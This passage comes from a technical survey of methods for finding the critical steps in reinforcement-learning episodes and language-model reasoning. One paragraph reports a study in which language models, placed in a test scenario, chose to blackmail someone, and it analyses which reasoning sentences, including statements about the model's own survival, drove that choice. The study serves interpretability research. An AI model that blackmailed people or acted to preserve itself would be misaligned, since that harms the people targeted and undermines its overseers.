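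To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues start from the steps with the highest constant weights and add other steps that correlate strongly with them according to k_t. This can extend the explanation to similar moments, but the starting steps are still at fixed positions. Suppose the key-and-door agent misses the key at step 2 because its controls slip, and takes it at step 3. If the constant weights mark step 2, the explanation starts from the failed attempt, and step 3 is added only if its embedding resembles that of step 2, even though different things happened at the two steps. A second variant replaces the constant weights with the output of a small network, so that each episode gets its own weights.

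### AIRS and weights for a single episode

Yu and colleagues built AIRS around weights of this second kind. They argue that constant weights are too general for security work, where an analyst may want to know why one particular malware sample escaped detection. AIRS passes the sequence of states through a recurrent network, giving x₁ to x_T, and predicts the return as

r̂ = θ(x₁)g(x₁) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b.

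θ and g are neural networks, and b is a constant. The network g reduces each x_t to a single number, and θ gives that number's weight. The importance score is the absolute value of θ(x_t).

Models that make identical predictions can give different importance scores. For example, doubling θ for one kind of state and halving g for the same states leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles the importance of those steps. AIRS limits this freedom by adding a stability term to its training objective. The term pushes the model to behave like a linear one around each episode, and so penalises weights that change quickly between similar states. Its coefficient was only 10⁻⁶ in the experiments, although its influence also depends on its size relative to the prediction error.

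AIRS then filters the scores. It measures how strongly the state at each position correlates with the final reward across episodes, keeps the scores in the continuous half of the episode with the highest correlation, and sets the rest to zero. The scores therefore depend partly on fixed positions again. In a selfish-mining task, where an agent tries to gain an unfair share of cryptocurrency, the method's performance dropped quickly when Yu and colleagues removed the filter.

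They tested the scores by replacing the agent's action at the top-scoring step with a random one. They then divided the average change in reward by the change from doing the same at a randomly chosen step, so a ratio of 1 means the scores did no better than chance. One task used CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulation of an attacker moving through a computer network. On randomly generated networks, the ratios were as follows:

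| Method | Ratio to random choice |
|---|---|
| AIRS | 1.07 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 1.03 |
| Attention | 1.03 |
| Huang and colleagues' critical states | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network with constant weights | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.96 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.93 |

Five of the eight methods did worse than choosing a step at random, and AIRS was only 7% better. Its lead was larger in some other tasks, including a driving simulation. Yu and colleagues did not test EDGE. The recurrent network with constant weights shares EDGE's final layer but lacks the Gaussian process, so its poor result here does not show how EDGE would have done.

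Speed is a clearer benefit. Yu and colleagues trained AIRS for the driving task and used it to explain 500 episodes in about 13 minutes. An exhaustive search, which replays each episode many times to randomise every step in turn, took them almost six days.

### A mask over video frames

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* presents the Deep State Identifier, which needs only video frames and the return of each episode. The method therefore suits recordings of people or robots without logged actions.

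It trains two networks. A return predictor G learns to predict the return y from a complete sequence of frames s. A detector D gives each frame a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers form a mask m. Multiplying the frames by m fades out those with low numbers, and multiplying by 1 − m fades out the others. The detector learns by minimising

λ_s L(G(s ∘ m), y) + λ_r ‖m‖₁ − λ_v L(G(s ∘ (1 − m)), y),

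where L is the prediction error, ∘ stands for multiplication frame by frame, and the λ's set the importance of each term. The first term asks for a good prediction from the marked frames, and the second keeps their number small. The third makes the prediction from the remaining frames as bad as possible, so that the detector doesn't leave out useful frames just to keep the mask small. Once trained, the detector can mark new videos without the return predictor.

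The researchers tested how the three terms work together in a grid world with a key and several doors. They labelled the critical states by hand and computed the F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the labelled states and marks few others. With all three terms, the score was 80.3. With the first term alone, the detector marked every state as critical and still scored 69.0, so the full method gained about 11 points over marking everything.

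The mask also creates sequences that could never occur. The return predictor learns from complete videos, but the detector's training relies on the predictor's output for videos with faded frames. Those predictions can't be checked by running the agent. The method therefore depends on the predictor generalising well to faded videos, and a frame could get a high score partly because the predictor is inaccurate when that frame is faded.

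### When a step only reveals the result

The inference from predicting the return to influencing it can fail in several ways.

A late step can reveal the effect of an earlier one. At step 5 of the key-and-door task, the door is either open or shut, which determines the return. EDGE could therefore put all its weight on step 5 and predict every return correctly. It would predict equally well with all its weight on step 4, where the agent's action matters, but its training objective does little to favor that solution. The recurrent network makes the problem worse because h₅ may also retain information about the key and the door, so a large weight on h₅ can reflect information from any earlier step.

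The Deep State Identifier has the same difficulty, since the frame at step 5 is enough to predict the return. Its third term helps somewhat by pushing the detector to mark step 4 as well, but it does not push the detector to drop step 5. If the detector marks only step 5, the frame at step 4 still shows whether the agent has reached the door with the key, and so whether its chance of success is 80% or zero.

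RUDDER avoids this error because its prediction stops changing once the result is clear, so step 5 scores zero. But the first sign of a result may not be its cause. Suppose the controls slip more often on some days, and a lamp at step 1 shows which days these are. The lamp changes the predicted return, so step 1 gets credit or blame even though both actions work equally well there.

These methods can also miss a necessary step if the agent never gets it wrong. If the key-and-door agent's controls slipped only at the door, it would take the key in every episode. Taking the key would then have no correlation with the return, and every method described here could give that step a score of zero. In AIRS, Yu and colleagues filter out such steps because, they argue, the steps appear in most episodes and have no impact on the final reward. The data support only the first claim, and in the key-and-door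 example the agent would always fail if it left the key at both opportunities.

An experiment can check whether a step that predicts the return also affects it. In one CyberBattleSim episode, AIRS marked an intermediate step at which the agent was repeatedly attacking machines it already controlled. Yu and colleagues replayed the episode up to that point, replaced one action with a random one, and let the agent continue. This time it took over the whole network, showing that the original action had mattered. They traced the behaviour to two faults in the task's reward. It did not penalise time, and it could give points for attacks between machines the agent already owned. Retraining with both faults corrected raised the attack's success rate from 89.3% to 99.7% on chain-shaped networks and from 80.5% to 92.5% on random ones.

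### How far back outcomes are informative

Even when the steps that predict the return also affect it, the final result may contain little information about an early step. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a lower bound on the number of episodes needed to detect such a step's effect.

The analysis considers a process of H steps with a result of success or failure, and compares two hypotheses that differ only in what happened at step t. It measures the difference between them just after that step by Δ², a chi-squared divergence, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of this divergence. By the end, at most η^(H−t)Δ² remains, and telling the hypotheses apart from the results with a total error of at most ε requires at least

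n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

episodes. The required number grows exponentially with the distance from the end. Solving for that distance gives the critical horizon, which for a fixed ε is roughly

H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

In Emadi's example, η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and the number of episodes n is one million, which gives a horizon of about 110 steps. Doubling n adds fewer than seven steps. If η is 0.7 instead, the horizon is only about 32 steps. In a process with two states, η = 0.9 means a chance of about 2.6% per step of switching states, so even rare changes can hide an early difference.

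The Pong data for the Deep State Identifier contain 21,500 training episodes of 200 steps each. With Emadi's example values for η and Δ², the horizon would be about 73 steps, so more than half of each episode would lie beyond it. Those values are only an illustration, and the values for Pong could be quite different.

Information can be lost much faster when an agent recovers from its mistakes. Without slipping controls, the key-and-door agent takes the key at step 3 if it missed the key at step 2. Both histories lead to the same state at step 4, so η is 0 for that transition, and no number of results can show whether the agent took the key at step 2. With slipping controls, a missed key still leads to the same state four times out of five, so η is at most 0.2.

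In such cases, the lost information also reflects the step's weaker influence on the return. If the agent nearly always recovers from a mistake, a low score for that mistake is correct. The bound is more of a problem when comparing early steps, whose scores may differ only because of noise. Emadi cites research in which value networks trained on language models' final answers gave nearly constant predictions for the early steps of reasoning. He argues that, under his assumptions, such predictions are the best possible given the data, not a fault in training. RUDDER scores would be close to zero for these steps.

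The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that every step makes the hypotheses harder to tell apart, which would not be true if the agent always kept a key once it had taken it and the key decided the outcome. The second is that the test uses only the final results. A model that learns how each state leads to the next could connect an early step to the outcome through the states in between, and might need far fewer episodes.

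Feedback during the episode also helps, because the loss of information starts over at each intermediate check. Intermediate rewards could serve as these checks, but EDGE adds them into a single total before training, so its prediction target no longer includes when the agent earned them.

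## Scores from replacing the agent's actions

An investigator who can run the agent again can measure a step's effect directly instead of inferring it from recorded returns. The investigator restores the environment to step t, replaces the agent's action with another, and lets the unchanged policy finish the episode. Repeating this many times and comparing the returns with those from runs that keep the original action gives the average change in return.

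### Replacing one action

The score is a difference between two averages:

I(t) = (1/n) Σ G_i(s_t, a_t) − (1/n) Σ G_i(s_t, a′_i).

Each sum covers n runs from state s_t. G_i is the return of run i, a_t is the agent's action, and a′_i is the replacement action in run i. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) defines the causal effect of a decision in nearly the same way, using random replacement actions and counting the return from the start of the episode.

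With enough runs, I(t) approaches the exact Q(s_t, a_t) minus the exact average Q-value of the replacements, so it avoids the errors in a learned network. The key-and-door task is deterministic, so one run per step is enough. The scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, the same as for max minus min.

Other tasks need far more runs. With n replacement runs at each of T steps, and an average of T/2 steps left to play, the simulator computes about nT²/2 steps. For an episode of 200 steps and n = 100, that is 20,000 runs and two million steps, and the comparison runs double both numbers. The scores are still rough. If the agent wins half its games, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to one percentage point would take about 19,000 replacement runs and as many comparison runs at each step.

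Wang and colleagues intervene in a causal model fitted to recorded runs, which requires no simulator. Their score measures the effect on the agent's later actions, not on its return.

### Altering many states in one run

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) replaces actions in many states at once to get more information from each run. It uses spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique from software testing. A tester runs a program on many inputs, records which statements each run executes, and suspects the statements that are executed often in failing runs and rarely in passing ones. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the replaced actions are treated as the possible faults, in place of program statements.

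The investigator first chooses a default action, such as repeating the last action, and a condition for passing, such as a reward above some threshold. Whenever a run reaches a new state, the algorithm replaces the policy's action with the default with probability μ, and it keeps to that choice if the run returns to the same state. It then labels the finished run as a pass or a fail. Pouget and colleagues adjusted the threshold to get a balance of passes and failures, which fault localisation needs. For each state, the algorithm counts the passing and failing runs with and without the replacement and turns the counts into a score. One of their four formulas, called Ochiai, is

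score = F_r / √((F_r + F_k)(F_r + P_r)),

where F_r and P_r are the numbers of failing and passing runs that replaced the action in that state, and F_k is the number of failing runs that kept the policy's action.

Pouget and colleagues used μ = 0.2 for their gridworld and Atari games. With that rate, and with the other action as the default, the key-and-door agent behaves just as it did with slipping controls. On average, 1,000 runs would give these counts:

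| State | Kept, pass | Kept, fail | Replaced, pass | Replaced, fail | Ochiai | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, key within reach | 640 | 160 | 128 | 72 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Step 3, key in hand | 512 | 128 | 128 | 32 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Step 3, no key | 128 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Step 4, key in hand | 768 | 0 | 0 | 192 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step 4, no key | 0 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 0.45 | 0 |

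The definitions printed in *Ranking Policy Decisions* treat the policy's action as the executed statement. Taken literally, they would give opening the door a score of 0, so the formula above swaps the roles of the policy's action and the replacement.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the formula. An agent at the door without a key fails whatever it does, yet this state scores 0.45, more than the state at step 2, where the agent takes the key. Every run that reaches the door without a key fails, so the formula links any replacement made there to failure, even though the replacement didn't cause it. The difference in pass rate between kept and replaced actions avoids this problem. Actions are replaced at random, so comparing runs that reach the same state is a fair experiment. McNamee and Chockler followed a similar procedure, using their causal effect in place of the fault-localisation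 formulas. Despite the causal effect's theoretical advantage, the two rankings performed about equally well on 20 gridworld tasks with lava to avoid.

Taking the key at step 2 scores 0.16 in the last column, although replacing that action alone does not reduce the agent's return. The score is above zero because the other replacements sometimes remove the agent's second chance at step 3. For a general replacement rate, the difference is μ(1 − μ), which shrinks to zero as replacements in the rest of the run become rarer. The score therefore describes an agent that makes more mistakes than the one in the recorded episode.

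### Keeping only the top-ranked decisions

To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues had the agent follow its policy only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They added states in order of rank until the agent recovered 90% of its original performance. For some of the tasks, the table gives the share of states in which they had to restore the policy and the share of steps at which the agent then followed it. The default action in these results is "repeat the last action".

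| Task | States, ranked | States, random order | Steps, ranked | Steps, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ranking clearly contains information about which states matter. But the two measures can differ widely, because a few states may make up most of an episode's time steps. Of the 23 Atari games, 17 reached the 90% mark, and in 13 of those the agent followed its own policy at more than 80% of steps. The ranking gives a short list of critical time steps for CartPole, Pong and Krull, but not for StarGunner.

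The comparison also somewhat favours the ranking, because at each point Pouget and colleagues report the best result from any of their four formulas but make no such selection for the random order. The gaps in Pong and CartPole look too large for this to explain.

In the six games that never reached 90%, the test runs missed too much of the game. In Boxing, 75% of the states that the agent later visited had not come up during ranking, so it took the default action in all of them and recovered only 30% of its performance. Pouget and colleagues reduced the problem by shrinking each Atari screen to 18 × 14 grey pixels, which merges similar states. This makes the ranking feasible, at about half an hour per game, but moments that look the same at this resolution get the same score.

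Pouget and colleagues compared a good policy in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, with a poor one taken from earlier in training. The two policies chose the same action in about 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states, against about 64% of states overall. Training seems to have corrected the most important decisions first, so the poor policy needed most improvement in states where success depended less on the agent's action.

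### What to put in the action's place

Measuring how much an action mattered requires specifying what the agent would have done instead. In the earlier example state, five of the six actions lead to a return of 1 and the sixth leads to 0, and the agent chooses one of the five.

| Replacement action | Score |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 1/6 |
| The worst action | 1 |
| No-op (do nothing) | 1 if doing nothing is the bad action, otherwise 0 |
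| Repeat the last action | 1 if the last action is the bad one here, otherwise 0 |
| Fresh sample from the policy | The probability that the policy picks the bad action |

A uniformly random replacement sometimes picks the agent's own action again. In the key-and-door task this happens half the time, so the score for opening the door would be 0.5 instead of 1. Using the worst action as the replacement measures how much damage was possible, which suits a safety analysis but is a poor measure of how likely the damage was. Doing nothing is not always a neutral replacement, because a robot arm holding a heavy object will drop it if it applies zero force.

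Replacing the agent's action with its previous one favors steps where the agent changes its action. An agent walking in a straight line already repeats its last action, so the replacement does nothing and the step can't score as important. In their MiniGrid task, Pouget and colleagues found that the points where the agent turns were more important than the straight stretches. That is plausible for navigation, but it also partly results from their choice of repeating the last action as the default.

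They repeated their experiments with random replacements and reported that the choice of default did not affect their conclusions, although it changed some of the numbers considerably. To recover 90% of its performance, the Pong agent needed its own policy at 96% of steps instead of 42%, and the Breakout agent at 95% instead of 54%. For Phoenix, the share fell from 97% to 71%. The Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid agents no longer reached 90%.

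Continuous actions can be changed slightly instead of being replaced with random ones. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds a small, normally distributed shift to every action in an episode and learns which shifts account for the change in total reward. This measures sensitivity to small errors, so a step where only a completely different action would have changed the result may get a low score. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead searches for a sequence of actions close to the recorded one that would have led to a better outcome. This sequence suggests what the agent should have done. For a failed episode, that may be more useful than a list of steps where random actions would have made the outcome worse.

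### Resampling a language model's reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same experiment to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each sentence of the reasoning counts as a step, and the final answer replaces the return. Restoring an earlier state is easy because the state is the text so far.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. From the start of every sentence, they had the model write 100 new continuations, and kept those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. The sentence's importance score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it. An average solution had 144 sentences, so scoring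 all of them takes about 14,400 continuations.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives the wrong answer, 20. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply there. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not identify this sentence as important because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the problems, sentences stating plans or doubts scored higher than calculations, which would usually have followed from the plan anyway.

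A model can also return to an idea after an experimenter removes it, just as the key-and-door agent takes the key at step 3 after missing it at step 2. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they have to resample before the idea stops reappearing. They also compute the importance score only from continuations in which nothing similar reappears. They tested four models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone, using 20 pieces of reasoning per model that ended in blackmail. The ordinary score was roughly the same for every kind of sentence. Under the stricter score, sentences that formed a plan had the largest effect, while statements about the model's own survival had almost none. However, the stricter score selects continuations by what happens later in them, and those in which an idea never returns may differ from the rest in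 other ways too.

Macar and colleagues also compared replacement sentences from different sources, all meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts changed the final decision very little. Sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The sentences from outside sources often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. An experiment that used only those sentences would have understated how much the step mattered.

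### When the agent lands in unfamiliar states

In a game or a robotics task, an unnatural replacement can have the opposite effect. The agent cannot ignore an action that has already moved it, and it may play badly from a position it has rarely or never been in. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing this by making an agent take k random actions before it regains control. They found that agents trained on the maze game Amidar made poor decisions in states only slightly different from the usual ones. In one example, filling in a single line segment, which brings the level closer to completion, cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten. No sequence of actions could have produced that exact state, so the example is more extreme than a replaced action. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives a reason to expect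 the same problem in reachable states: a policy that only has to be optimal along its own best path is likely to overfit to the states on that path.

The loss measured after a replacement therefore includes both damage that even a perfect player could not repair and the effects of the agent's own later mistakes. Suppose the key-and-door agent took the key at step 2 in almost all of its training and never learned to take it at step 3. Replacing the action at step 2 would then make it fail, so the step would score 1 instead of 0, even though the recorded episode and the rules of the task are the same.

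A score of 1 is accurate for this agent, because its return depends on step 2. But it would be wrong to conclude that the task requires taking the key at the first opportunity. To check whether a step matters to the task or only to this agent, an investigator can let a stronger agent finish some of the altered runs. Witty and colleagues used a similar check when they trained separate benchmark agents for each altered condition.

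### When one step is too short to matter

Many robots and simulators choose actions dozens of times a second, so a replaced action lasts only a moment. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that when the dynamics and the value function are smooth,

Q(s,a) = V(s) + O(δt),

where δt is the duration of a step. During that time, an action can move the state only by an amount proportional to δt, and the reward collected in the step is proportional to δt as well. As the steps get shorter, every action's effect shrinks towards zero.

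When an agent acts more often, replacing a single action changes the return less, but the randomness in the return does not shrink. Going from 10 to 50 actions a second makes each effect about a fifth as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes 25 times as many runs per step. There are also five times as many steps to score, and each run is five times as many steps long, so the scoring takes about 625 times as many simulated steps in total.

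Replacing all the actions within about half a second restores a measurable effect. The score then applies to the whole window, so the investigator knows somewhat less precisely when the important moment was. The theorem doesn't cover sudden events, because the value function isn't smooth there. For example, if a paddle is about to miss a ball by a pixel, a single frame can still decide the point.

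### Steps that matter only together

Replacing one action at a time also misses critical steps when the agent has a backup. In the key-and-door task, replacing the action at step 2 or step 3 alone changes nothing, but replacing both makes the agent fail. Testing only single steps would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the agent doesn't need the key.

The number of combinations of time steps grows too quickly to test them all. An episode of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of reasoning does not yet fully handle conclusions that a model can reach by several independent routes.

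Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for groups of states without listing every combination. They produce one set of runs with most actions replaced and keep the successful ones to find which decisions are enough for success. They produce another set with few actions replaced and keep the failures to find which decisions the agent could not do without. They then use principal component analysis, a standard way of finding variables that vary together, to pick out states that tend to appear in the same runs. They rank each group by the reward the agent earns when it follows its policy only in that group.

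In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, this method recovered the agent's performance with fewer states than Pouget and colleagues' ranking needed. Levin and Chockler infer that some states in Krull have little effect individually but a large effect together. They did not test this inference directly by comparing the effects of a group's members separately and together. They chose Bowling and Krull because the games suited the method best, and in many other games it beat only one of the two main baselines.

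Cheng and colleagues' *StateMask* avoids listing combinations in another way, by training a network to decide which steps to randomise.

### Shapley values over steps

Cooperative game theory has a standard way to divide a result among players whose contributions overlap. Let the players be the steps of an episode, and let v(K) be the expected return when the policy chooses the action at the steps in K and the replacement takes over at all the others. The Shapley value of step i, in the form given by *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is

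φ_i = Σ |K|! (T − |K| − 1)! / T! × [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)],

where the sum runs over all sets K of steps that don't include i. The same number comes from a simpler procedure. Start with every action replaced, give the steps back to the policy one at a time in a random order, and record how much the return rises when step i's turn comes. The average over all orders is φ_i.

Steps 1 and 5 of the key-and-door task never change the result, so only the order of the other three matters. The agent succeeds once it controls step 4 and at least one of steps 2 and 3.

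| Order of return to the policy | Step that turns failure into success |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 |

Opening the door therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and steps 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the agent's return and the return with every action replaced (efficiency). Steps that contribute equally to every combination, as steps 2 and 3 do, get equal scores (symmetry), and steps that never contribute get zero (the null-player property). The Shapley value is the only division that has these properties and is also additive, meaning that the scores for a sum of two rewards are the sums of the scores for each reward.

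The key now receives credit, but half of that credit goes to step 3, where the agent in the recorded episode already had the key and either action would have worked. The score at step 3 reflects what the policy would have done there without the key. This is useful for understanding the policy's fallback behavior, but it may seem odd to a reader who expects the score to explain what happened in this episode.

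Longer episodes raise a more serious problem. When steps are returned to the agent in random order, each step is equally likely to come at any position, so half the time the agent controls fewer than half of the other steps. A Pong agent that moves at random that often has probably already lost, and returning one more action to it changes little. Much of the computation would then go to comparing two losing games, in states unlike those the agent trained on.

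The exact calculation needs 2ᵀ sets of steps, which is 32 for the key and the door but about 10⁶⁰ for an episode of 200 steps. Sampling orders takes far fewer runs. If the task is deterministic and the result is a win or a loss, each order takes 201 runs, so 1,000 orders take about 200,000. If returning a step to the policy never turns a win into a loss, the average score is at most 1/200, or 0.005, and a step with that score has a standard error of about 0.002 after 1,000 orders. Grouping the steps into 20 blocks of ten would cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten and raise the maximum average score to 0.05, but the explanation would be coarser.

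Bogdan and colleagues cite a 2023 post by Leo Gao that applies Shapley values to the reasoning steps of language models. But most published Shapley methods for reinforcement learning use the features of a state as players. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) set out this approach, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) developed a counterfactual variant. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explanations of the agent's behaviour, its expected return and its own prediction of that return. In its dice game example, learning that one die shows 6 raises the predicted return to 0.90, so the 6 gets a positive value. Calculating Shapley values takes a lot of computation even with features as players, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to estimate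 them. *ReShap* (2026), which handles agents with many possible actions, still attributes each decision to state features.

When the expected return is being explained, the values assigned to all the features in a state add up to the difference in expected return between observing the whole state and observing none of it. That sum comes closer to a score for a time step, but it measures how much the information affects the expected return, not how much the action does. An agent that takes the same action in every state would score zero at every step, even one where any other action would have lost the game.

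## Learned masks that randomise the unimportant steps

StateMask trains a network to learn which of an agent's actions it can randomise without changing the return, instead of measuring the damage from replacing an action. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's own action. Training took from 800 steps for CartPole to 80 million for StarCraft II, but afterwards a new episode needs only one pass through the network per step.

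### The mask network

At each step, the mask network takes the current state and outputs the probability of randomising the agent's action. The method then draws a binary number m_t, which is 1 with that probability. If m_t is 1, a random action replaces the agent's action; otherwise the agent's action goes ahead. Cheng and colleagues specify that the random action differs from the agent's own, so in the key-and-door task it is always the other action. The importance score of a step is the probability of keeping the agent's action.

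The network does not receive the agent's action as input, so two steps in the same state get the same score even if a stochastic policy picks a good action in one episode and a bad one in another.

Training the mask is itself a reinforcement-learning problem with two actions, keep and randomise. The target agent counts as part of the environment. In games with several players, each agent to be explained gets its own mask, and all the policies stay fixed. The goal is to

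minimise |η(masked) − η(original)|,

where η now stands for an agent's expected discounted return. Cheng and colleagues estimate η(original) in advance by averaging 500 runs.

The absolute value is there because a flawed agent may do better when some of its actions are random. A step where the agent reliably makes a mistake matters to its return, and a mask that randomised the action there would change that return.

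### Keeping the training stable

The simplest way to handle the absolute value is to compare the masked agent's return with the original agent's before each update. If the masked return is lower, the update raises it, and otherwise the update lowers it. But an update can overshoot. If the original return is 0.5 and the masked return is 0.48, one update might raise the masked return to 0.55 and the next might lower it to 0.46, so it could keep oscillating around the target without settling.

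Cheng and colleagues therefore look for updates that cannot widen the gap. They borrow an estimate from trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far a policy can change at once. The estimate predicts a new mask's return from episodes played with the old one:

L(new) = η(old) + Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_m π_new(m|s) A_old(s,m).

Here ρ(s) measures how often the agent visits state s under the old mask, π_new(m|s) is the new mask's probability of choice m (keep or randomise the action) in state s, and A_old is the advantage of that choice under the old mask. The prediction does not account for how a new mask changes which states the agent visits. The resulting error is at most C · KL_max, where C is a constant and KL_max is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two masks in any state.

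A new mask is at least as close to the target as the old one if

η(old) ≤ η(new) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old).

For example, if the original return is 0.5 and the old mask gives 0.3, any new return from 0.3 to 0.7 will do. Adding the error margin gives two conditions on the prediction:

L(new) ≥ η(old) + C · KL_max

L(new) + C · KL_max ≤ 2η(original) − η(old).

An update that meets both conditions cannot widen the gap. But once the masked agent outperforms the original, no update can meet both, because the lower limit is then above the upper one.

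The algorithm that Cheng and colleagues run is a looser version. Using the constant C can make the updates very small, so they limit the average divergence to δ instead of penalising the largest one. The mask then maximises L(new), subject to that limit, to

L(new) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old) − δ,

and to a minimum share c of randomised steps. The proof does not strictly cover this version, but the training curves, averaged over three random seeds, show the gap shrinking until it levels off in all ten tasks.

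To enforce the upper limit on L, the algorithm uses a primal-dual method, which alternates between updating the mask and updating a multiplier λ. The mask's update maximises

E[sgn(1 − λ) · min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)A) + w · P(randomise)],

where A is the advantage A_old of the mask's choice, and r is the new probability of that choice divided by the old one. The clipping comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, and removes the incentive to change the mask too much in a single update. The sparsity term, weighted by w, rewards the mask for randomising. It takes the place of the minimum share c, so the final objective no longer guarantees that the mask will randomise any particular number of steps.

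The multiplier's update minimises

λ(2η(original) − η(old) − δ − L(new)), with λ ≥ 0.

λ starts at zero, rises while the predicted return is above the limit, and falls while it is below. As long as λ is less than 1, the mask learns to raise the masked agent's return. Once λ exceeds 1, the sign changes and the mask learns to lower it. Training can therefore still switch direction, as in the simple approach, but it does so only after λ has built up, so a single overshoot need not trigger a reversal.

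### How well the masked agents kept their returns

Cheng and colleagues compared the original and masked agents in ten tasks. They used 500 runs for each experiment and repeated each experiment three times. The relative error is the difference between the two agents' returns divided by the size of the original agent's return.

| Task | Original return | Relative error | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% | 0 |
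| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% | 0 |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% | 0.0001 |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% | 0.001 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% | 0 |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% | 0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% | 0.00001 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% | 0 |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% | 0.001 |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% | 0.001 |

The mean error is 5.17% and the largest is 14.98%. The returns are discounted, so a Pong agent that wins about 90% of its rounds has a return of only 0.20.

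Relative errors are hard to compare between tasks because the original returns differ so much. The 7.78% error in Kick-And-Defend is a difference of about 0.01, and the 11.02% error in Breakthrough is about 0.11, on a scale where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1. In You-Shall-Not-Pass and Pendulum, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the original agent's return over the three repetitions, so it could easily be noise.

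The masks therefore met their objective, with some loss of performance in Breakthrough and DouDizhu. The more actions they randomised, the more impressive this result is.

### The mask that never randomises

A mask that keeps every action reproduces the original agent exactly, so it meets the objective perfectly. But it gives every step the same score, which doesn't show which steps matter. Cheng and colleagues recognised this trivial solution and introduced the minimum share of randomised steps to rule it out. However, w is 0 in five of the ten tasks, and in those tasks the objective does not reward randomising.

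The return alone is not enough to tell whether a mask has found the unimportant steps. In CartPole, for example, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, for up to 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a full episode is worth 99.34, which is the figure in the table. An error of zero means that the masked agent also balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. It could have done so because its mask learned when a random push is harmless or because the mask randomised almost nothing.

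The mask ratio, the share of steps that the mask randomises, would distinguish between the two. Cheng and colleagues plot it for only two games, Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, in a test of how sensitive the method is to w. They trained masks with w set to 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. A sparsity term could increase the mask ratio, while the fidelity of the explanations changed little.

This result is reassuring about You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the main experiments used w = 0, but it does not show how much the masks randomised in Kick-And-Defend, CartPole, Pendulum and StarCraft II. A stable fidelity score does not show that a mask randomises much either, because the fidelity test uses only the order of the scores. A mask could keep every action with a probability between 0.98 and 1 and still rank the steps well.

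A mask might learn a useful ranking even with w = 0, plausibly because of how training changes its initial probabilities. A newly initialised network usually gives similar probabilities to keeping the agent's action and randomising it. Training then raises the probability of keeping the action wherever a random one lowers the return. Where the choice makes no difference, training has no consistent effect, so the probability may stay near its starting point. In that case, the ranking comes from the course of training, since a mask that keeps every action satisfies the objective equally well. The ranking could then depend on when training stops and how the network generalises across states.

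In CartPole, attacks on the steps that StateMask ranked highest did more damage than attacks on the steps chosen by the three baselines. StateMask's CartPole scores therefore clearly contain some information about which steps matter, whatever the mask ratio was.

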